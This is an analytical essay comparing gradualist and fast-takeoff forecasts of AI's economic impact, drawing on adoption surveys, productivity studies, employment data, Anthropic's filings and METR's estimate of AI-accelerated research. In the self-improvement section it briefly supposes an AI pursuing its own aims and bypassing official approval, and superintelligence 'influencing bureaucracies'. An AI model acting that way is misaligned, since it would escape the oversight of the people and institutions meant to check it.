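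A steam-powered factory typically had one big engine that turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, even if that was inconvenient for the work. When switching to electricity, many owners at first just replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. He found that it saved energy, but the more important benefit was greater output from the same labour and capital.

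Owners were slow to make the change, David argued, because their old plants still worked and it didn't pay to replace them. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, revisits his explanation. Individual motors spread widely only in the 1920s. Owners could then arrange a factory around its production line, but they also had to reorganise the work and hire and train people differently, which they learned to do by trial and error. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay between Edison's first central generating station and a visible effect on productivity at nearly 40 years.

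Only part of this explanation applies to AI. A company can use a language model over its existing internet connection, without rebuilding its premises, but it may still have to reorganise its work. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, listed what a new general-purpose technology requires besides equipment: skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind. He wrote that putting all this in place "typically requires decades, rather than years", and warned that the results could be bad in the meantime, because companies spend money on approaches that don't work. David called himself a cautious optimist about computers and thought that a strong recovery in productivity might well come, but not automatically. He said enthusiasts had "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, because they saw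 the distant future clearly but missed the obstacles just ahead.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the rapid growth in AI users doesn't show that AI is spreading faster than electricity did, because access is not the same as intensity of use. In August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But the study that produced the 40% figure also estimated that people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. A computer also cost far more than a chatbot, so comparing the number of users makes AI adoption look faster than it was. They think AI may even have spread more slowly than personal computers when measured by hours of use.

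The objection partly succeeds against the third premise, that each stage has its own speed limits. People clearly don't need decades to try AI, since trying it takes no new wiring and little money. The figures are from 2024, and heavier use since then would strengthen the objection. The objection is much weaker against the claim about diffusion, since a ministry can give every official a chatbot and still keep all its approval procedures. In his talk for How to Think About Technology, Lee Vinsel described adoption as a social process in which people hear about a tool, watch early users and learn whether it works for them. Managers can speed up the decision to adopt AI by ordering their staff to use it, but this may do little to speed up the learning.

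### Diffusion and national power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University's Elliott School, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries than by dominating a few new ones (reviewed in Wellisz, 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Governments often talk about AI as a race to build the best model, and Ding thinks this view is mistaken about how technology makes countries powerful.

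Ding studied the first and second Industrial Revolutions and the rivalry between the United States and Japan in information technology for lessons about competition in AI. He told ECIPE (2025), a European think tank, that all three cases contradicted the usual story, in which the country that innovates first in a leading industry wins. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises the Japanese case. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Instead, a broad pool of software engineers and computer scientists allowed American companies to use computers in more kinds of work. Ding calls such a pool "skill infrastructure" and thinks the United States is better placed than China to build one for AI.

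Elliott School's *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) introduces a Foreign Affairs article in which Ding wrote that "innovation only gets you so far" unless people adopt the results. A minister who accepts this would worry less about whether her country has a leading AI company and more about whether its technical colleges train enough people who can make AI work in an ordinary factory or clinic.

Three cases are not many, but they support, at the scale of whole countries, the first premise that effects come from use. They don't show that diffusion must take decades. If one country can spread a technology much faster than another by training engineers, the pace depends partly on policy, and a government that believed Ding might shorten the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

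### When most of the work speeds up and the rest does not

The fifth premise, that better models alone don't remove outside limits, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a city takes ten working days to issue a building permit. Officials spend six days checking drawings and writing up the decision, and the other four go on a site visit, a consultation with the neighbours and a signature. If an AI does the six days' work ten times faster, in 0.6 of a day, the permit takes 4.6 days and the whole process runs about 2.2 times faster.

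If a later AI does the same work a hundred times faster, the permit takes 4.06 days. If the work becomes instant, the permit still takes four days, which is 2.5 times faster than before, and no further improvement in AI at those tasks can beat that. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of a process *s* times faster and the rest is unchanged, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

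As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), so the share soon matters more than the speed. If AI could also take over two of the remaining four days' work, at ten times the old speed, the permit would take 2.8 days, whereas extra speed on the original tasks alone could never bring it below four.

The calculation is limited because it follows a single permit from start to finish. The office might handle many more permits at once if its officials had less to do on each. Issuing permits more than twice as fast would also be a big achievement. The example shows why better models eventually stop helping, but it doesn't prove that AI helps very little.

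In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine software development because AI is most capable there, companies have adopted it exceptionally fast and few regulations restrict its use. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With AI agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software.

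Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the process was coding. If eight times as much code means that coding went eight times as fast, and if releases track the speed of the whole process, then coding originally made up about 26% of the process. Earlier studies found a range of 9% to 61% of working time, which includes this estimate. On these assumptions, instant coding would increase releases by only about 36% from the old level. The assumptions are crude, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job, and each release may now contain more than it used to.

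Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work, and most other knowledge work, as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. Engineers decide what to build, write it, and then test it, maintain it and answer for it if it fails. AI has shrunk the middle layer, executing, but the outer layers need someone who understands the customer, the business and the code. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. They also looked into layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit that executives or the press had linked to AI, and found a better explanation for each, such as financial trouble or pressure from an investor.

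They give good evidence for why writing code faster has not led to mass layoffs, but their evidence about the future of the outer layers is weaker. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can make it too, so human judgement moves on to harder decisions. They think this can continue indefinitely because software keeps growing more complex. That may be right, but it assumes that people will stay better than AI at those harder decisions. They also say that teams have to check AI's code because today's AI is so unreliable, but this reason would weaken as AI improved. The software industry also took up coding agents in a few years, not decades, which counts against one part of the general argument.

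Kokotajlo and others who expect fast change answer the arithmetic more directly by saying that a sufficiently capable AI could do the other 40% as well. Unlike a dynamo, which could not help to redesign a factory, an AI might work out how to reorganise an office, connect itself to the old databases, test the result and train the staff. Yascha Mounk put a version of this to Narayanan in Persuasion, saying that existing companies find it hard to reform themselves but new "AI-native corporations" could organise around AI from the start. David's history partly supports him, because a new company has no serviceable old plant that would be wasteful to replace.

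This objection challenges both the fourth and fifth premises, because it denies that the limits are beyond AI's reach. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their essay on software engineers that liability laws and industry regulations already make people accountable for what they deliver, and that society can choose to keep it that way even if the technical obstacles disappear. An AI can prepare all the evidence a medical regulator wants, but it cannot grant its own approval. It also cannot go to prison or pay damages itself, so someone else has to accept the risk of letting it work unsupervised.

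The objection holds for delays caused by work such as integrating software, writing manuals or cleaning up data. A good enough AI could shorten that work and remove some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The objection fails where the obstacle is permission, although permission is a weaker barrier than it looks. Curl and colleagues themselves observe that Uber and Airbnb succeeded partly by paying their fines and growing so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they were doing. But LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits since at least 2011 over whether it practises law without a licence, and has had to change how it operates. Cruise, a self-driving taxi company with a poorer safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence, fell behind and was due to close in 2025. Legal limits are likely to hold best where a mistake can injure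 someone in public and a regulator can quickly withdraw a licence, and less well where customers like the service and the harm takes years to appear.

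## What adoption, productivity and employment data show

The two accounts predict similar economic statistics for 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects throughout, while Kokotajlo's team expects large effects only after AI has automated AI research. A low adoption rate or a stable unemployment rate therefore fits both accounts, and another two years of similar figures would also fit both, according to the teams' joint forecast for 2029.

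In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil by late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help much less with finished products than with the tasks it speeds up, so automation across many sectors at once would be evidence against their view. National statistics can't yet provide similar evidence against the Kokotajlo team's forecast, because it depends on what happens inside a few AI laboratories.

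### What counts as using AI

People use "adoption" for at least four things: access to a tool, any use of it, the amount of work done with it, and its effect on output, wages or jobs. If an accountancy firm gives all 300 of its staff a chatbot, but only one partner has used it in the past fortnight, to reword an email, then everyone has access and the economic effect is nil. Most surveys would still count the firm as an AI user, just as they would count a rival that has AI prepare most of its tax returns.

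Counts of individual users have this weakness too. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, about a tenth of the world's population. The figure shows that AI is easy to try, but it provides almost no evidence about work, because someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user.

### How many firms use AI

The best official data on AI adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which every two weeks sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses from a pool of 1.2 million. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In September 2023, 3.7% of firms said yes, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. Two years later the share was roughly 10%, ranging from 7% to 13% by firm size.

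The bureau then broadened the question to cover use in "any of its business functions". A company that used AI only to write advertisements could now say yes, and 17.3% of companies did so in the first survey with the new wording. The software developer Simon Willison, who reviewed the bureau's documents for *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), points out that answers to the two questions are not directly comparable. A single line drawn from 3.7% to the present would show a surge at the end of 2025 that came largely from the change in wording.

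On the broader question, AI use rose to 24.6% of firms in the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Use is much more common among large firms. In averages that Willison had an AI model calculate from the bureau's files, it rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October among firms with at least 250 employees, while every group of firms with fewer than 50 employees was between 21% and 24%. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at one. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news article about a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

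Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous. In Kent Applied's chart, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI by early October, more than the average for all firms. This doesn't necessarily contradict their prediction, because the survey counts a clinic that uses AI to write appointment reminders the same as one that uses it to diagnose cancer.

People have already drawn wrong conclusions from short-term changes in the series. After the Census release of 20 November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. It called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Over the following year, use at the largest firms rose by about ten points, as measured by the new survey question.

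The opposite mistake is to extend a rise in a straight line. Rounded figures of 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026 give a rise of half a point a month, and at that rate reaching 50% would take another 56 months. More exact and more recent figures show a rise of 7.3 points in about 10.6 months, or 0.69 points a month, which leaves 37 months to go. Using more precise figures and three more months of data brings the forecast forward by well over a year.

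A straight line is also the wrong shape. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first while few firms have a neighbour to learn from, then quickly, then slowly again as the willing run out. A standard way to write this is

monthly growth = *r* × *s* × (1 − *s*/*c*),

where *s* is the share of firms using AI, *c* is the ceiling at which use levels off, and *r* sets the pace. The two Census figures determine *r* once somebody has chosen *c*, but nobody knows *c*, and the forecast depends heavily on it.

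| Assumption | When half of firms use AI |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the rounded figures to July 2026 | March 2031 |
| Straight line from the figures to October 2026 | Autumn 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off at 100% of firms | End of 2028 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% | End of 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off at 40% | Never |

All but the last of these dates are closer to Kokotajlo's timescale than to "decades", but they concern the decision to use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor never said that this decision would take decades for every task. Later survey results may be harder to compare now that the question's wording has changed. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked firms since 19 October 2026 whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A firm that answers yes is reporting that it uses ordinary AI, which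 has no bearing on whether superintelligence exists.

### How much people use it

AI adoption looks much smaller when measured by hours of use, which is a better measure than the number of users. The 2024 estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on put AI use at no more than 3.5% of working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect so far on their firm's productivity or employment.

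The gap between 69% in this survey and about a fifth of firms in the Census figures for the same months is a reason to treat both with caution. The researchers asked different people in different countries, and executives may count uses that people filling in a government form leave out. Surveys of workers also differ. Mint reported one in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025, and another in which daily use at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6% of working-age adults in a year.

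Average hours also don't show how much the heaviest users use AI. A person can now leave an agent working while doing something else, and the agent's hours don't appear in any survey of how people spend their time. A low share of working hours spent using AI is therefore becoming weaker evidence that AI does little of the work.

### From more code to more software

Heavy AI use is easiest to study in programming, because software records almost everything a developer does. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The executive chose to measure productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it goes into the main program.

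The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers who adopt AI early tend to be more productive anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption. They used coworkers whose AI use had not changed to estimate what would have happened without adoption. The analysis included the 564 developers with enough months of activity, 113 of whom never adopted AI.

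The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After removing changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Output rose by only about 12% when developers first used AI, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. The size of the gain is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted put the average at about 14% and 18%. Neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

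Reviewers then became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84%. The share of changes the company had to reverse did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss a slow build-up of code that nobody at the company understands.

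Both camps can cite this company as evidence. Its engineers needed months of practice, and the gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12%, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, in older ones. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors while they kept their old shafts and belts. But this company reorganised its code reviewing in less than a year, whereas factories took decades to rearrange their machines. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case, with new code, unlimited AI budgets and enthusiastic managers, and call their estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average. They also stress that pull requests measure activity and that they could not measure the value of the extra code.

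*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, comes closer to answering that question. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI privately. The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, increased commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

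The gains shrank at each stage towards a finished product. Developers using all three kinds of tool submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as much software. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of eight times as many lines of code matches the estimate for interactive agents alone, and those agents increased releases by only 20%. Using the 20% figure, coding would originally have made up about 19% of the process, instead of the 26% calculated from a 30% rise in releases.

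Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, which measures how easily the first can replace the second. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. They estimated it at 0.25, which means that even unlimited code would produce a limited increase in software as long as people have to do the later stages.

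More new applications have appeared since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that the researchers examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit. Even so, this is the clearest support in the data for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that speeding up one task has a limited effect on the whole process. The study covers tools only up to early 2026, and better agents could take over some of the reviewing and releasing that held output back.

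### Young workers and recent graduates

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do, and compared employment in the higher- and lower-ranked ones.

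Across all ages, they found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the exposed ones.

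The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little increase in departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while jobs in which AI mainly assists the worker held steady or grew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap, though this pattern is what one would expect if it had. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for the education a job requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

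Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the same damage in the government's household survey. They examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026 because many graduates enter the job market in summer, and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI at work for an effect to show. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3% in those months, according to Reporter, a Greek news site that relayed the Washington Post's account. In the summers since 2022 it had ranged from 6.3% to 7.8%, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't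 change the result.

The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a hotel job isn't counted as a programmer in the payroll data, but she is not unemployed. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate effect on a narrow group. Fairlie and Wu have good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment, but much weaker evidence against a gradual decline in entry-level jobs in a few occupations, which is what the payroll data suggest.

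Graduates' troubles may have causes other than AI. Employ America notes that their advantage over other workers was already shrinking in the 2010s. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that can be done remotely, and many of those are also exposed to AI, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum pointed to a study of more than 21,000 American firms. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% over the two years after adoption. This is evidence against the idea that companies stop hiring juniors once they adopt AI, but firms that spend heavily on AI may be growing fast for other reasons. They may also be taking business from competitors that then hire less.

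This evidence partly supports *AI 2027*'s scenario of turmoil among junior programmers. Their job prospects have worsened, but over three and a half years and mainly because employers created fewer new jobs. The payroll data also end in June, before the turmoil in the scenario begins.

### The national figures

The latest official statistics show nothing resembling mass automation. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and unemployment fell to 4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from 9,700 in 2025 but less than half the 166,000 of 2023 and 2024. Some economists think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because of retirements and the crackdown on immigration.

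The November job losses came largely in warehousing, transport, government, and hotels, restaurants and bars. Employment in professional services and the information sector, where exposure to AI is high, changed little, according to El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%*. One month's figures are weak evidence. The government cut its estimate of September's job gains from 60,000 to 3,000, and the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November for reasons the official data do not establish, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*.

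The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 while employers added few workers, so output per worker must have risen. AI could be part of the reason, but the boom in building data centres also adds to output directly, whether or not anyone uses them productively. It has also created jobs in factories and construction. National totals also reflect interest rates, trade policy and migration, so an effect on a few hundred thousand junior office workers could easily go unnoticed.

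### What AI companies earn

The strongest evidence of speed comes from AI companies' accounts. Anthropic had to publish its finances when it applied to list its shares, so its figures are more reliable than earlier leaked estimates. Annual figures in such a filing must be audited, though half-year figures usually are not. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

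Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. That implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so second-quarter revenue was nearly two and a half times first-quarter revenue. Even at the slower pace, revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Four quarters at the third quarter's level would total $67 billion, more than the roughly $50 billion that Mint gave a year earlier as the whole industry's annual AI revenue.

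Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Few products have grown like this, and the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are only dabbling. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to counting users doesn't apply here, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges based on how much customers use.

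But revenue is a poor guide to how widely AI has spread, since five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's. It is an even poorer guide to what customers get for their money. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose about 20-fold, from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The spending may still have been worth it, because $856 is small next to an engineer's monthly salary. If many customers are like this company, though, Anthropic's sales could keep multiplying for some time while its customers' output grows far more slowly.

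## Whether AI that improves itself would break the pattern

Kokotajlo's team expects the great change to start in one activity, AI research, at a handful of companies. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Companies have moved toward this gradually. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code and documents by hand until 2023, then pasted in short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 had coding agents that could write whole files. Dynamos didn't do research on dynamos, so the history of factories is a weaker guide to AI's effect on AI research than to its effect on a hospital or a law firm. Computers are a closer precedent because engineers have long used them to design faster computers, but people still did the research.

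### From automated research to superintelligence

In mid-2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and the resulting models to be capable enough to make the gradualists' calculations irrelevant. Their argument has five steps, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a reply to each.

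| Step in the argument | Narayanan and Kapoor's reply |
|---|---|
| AI becomes able to do AI research within two to ten years. | An AI that capable would have to learn from the real world, which limits the pace. |
| AI companies put it to work at once. | Benefits and risks come mainly from use in the wider world, so faster research changes little by itself. |
| Research then keeps getting faster. | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and AI's share of the work will grow gradually. |
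| The resulting AI far exceeds human ability. | In many real tasks chance sets the limit, and trained people are already close to it. |
| That AI overcomes the remaining obstacles. | The obstacles lie outside the AI system, so a better design can't remove them. |

The step about AI companies is the hardest to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence of slow adoption from cautious institutions, while the AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. In mid-2025 xAI released an update of Grok that called itself "MechaHitler", briefly withdrew it and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan still sees about as many patients as before, so the survey is poor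 evidence that medicine is changing fast. But the self-improvement loop requires adoption only by AI companies, which are skilled at using their own models, face few rules and already use them.

The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit of ability should sit at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified a small group of amateurs who did better, and teams of them with statistical tools later did better still. A reader who agreed with the post's conclusion objected in the comments that such improvements tend to shrink, as they do in running records. The objection is fair, because the history of forecasting makes it likely that AI can beat the best people but gives no reason to expect runaway improvement. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting in particular may have little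 room left for improvement.

The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars have developed slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to the consequences of mistakes on real roads. The AI Futures Project argues that the roads can't be what makes learning slow, because a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and sometimes passably in 10 or 20 hours. It attributes the delay to AI needing far more data than a person does, and expects that need to shrink. The commenter replied that the teenager may be reusing evolved circuits for balance and movement, which nobody knows how to program. Teenagers still show that fast learning from the real world is possible, but not that all knowledge can be gained this quickly. For example, if a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a more efficient learner can't get the result sooner.

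The last step has the least support. The AI Futures Project says that companies with superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, such as by "influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape". As evidence that officials already rely on AI, it cites a survey of government employees in which 51% used it daily or several times a week. But an official who drafts a permit with AI may still have to consult the neighbours. The gradualists therefore have the stronger argument about economic growth, but perhaps not about danger, because an AI that pursued its own aims would have no reason to seek official approval.

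### How strong the loop has to be

Whether research would keep getting faster depends on how much further progress each improvement makes possible. Suppose a laboratory makes one unit of progress, and the better AI that results produces another 0.6 of a unit. That 0.6 leads to 0.36 more, then 0.216, and so on. The additions shrink, and the total settles at 2.5. In general, if each unit yields *r* further units and *r* is below 1, the total approaches

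1 / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and the total never settles.

| Further progress from each unit (*r*) | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 20 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 57 | Never |

If the first round of self-improvement yields one unit of progress and each later round yields 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total after five rounds is 4.1 units. With a multiplier of 1.1, the total is 6.1 units, a difference that imprecise measurements could easily hide. Yet the first total would level off at 10 units, while the second would keep growing. Early data from a real laboratory may therefore fail to show whether its progress will fizzle out.

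The speed of improvement depends on how long each round takes as well as on *r*. A loop with an *r* of 1.1 and one round a year would take two decades to reach 57 units, which even Narayanan and Kapoor might consider normal. *r* can also change. It would fall if good ideas became harder to find or experiments used up the available computing power, and it would rise if AI took over tasks that had held researchers back. Every real loop eventually reaches a physical limit, so what matters in practice is how far it gets before then.

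### Measuring how long AI can work alone

For several years, the best-known sign of AI's progress towards doing research was the *time horizon*, a measure developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run AI models on the same tasks, and estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

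METR tested the length of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, could complete. This time horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that horizons at the 50% rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019.

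The difference between the two success rates matters less in AI research than in a hospital, where a surgeon can't perform an operation several times and keep the best result. A computer can score the results of many research tasks, so a company can run several attempts and use the best one. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of four will succeed about 94% of the time.

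By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable estimates above that. The Decoder had described an early sign of this problem in METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which had an upper end of more than 20 hours. METR attributed this to limited data. Researchers can measure a horizon only with tasks that the model often fails. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, many different estimates fit the results, and each new task takes a skilled person days of work. The measure therefore became least informative at the time when models became strong enough to make a self-improvement loop a serious possibility.

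### What METR found inside Anthropic

Company records offer more direct evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In a study for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) proposed that planners revise their slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Extending six months of data by nearly a year is risky, as the Census figures on AI adoption showed.

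A share of work is also different from a gain in speed. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it thought exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

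METR's staff had access to that report because they spent 11 weeks inside the company, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and drew on about 15 interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

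METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the speedup.

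METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration but stressed how uncertain this was, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Workers can badly misjudge their own productivity, and even accurate estimates would not show how fast the company as a whole was moving.

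The two figures can both be right. Research would go twice as fast overall if AI made about 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would go only about 2.2 times as fast as before, unless AI also took over some of the other 45%. So if the polls are roughly right, further gains depend mainly on how many more research tasks AI can do. METR learned from its interviews that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, but saw some signs that AI's independent contributions would soon grow.

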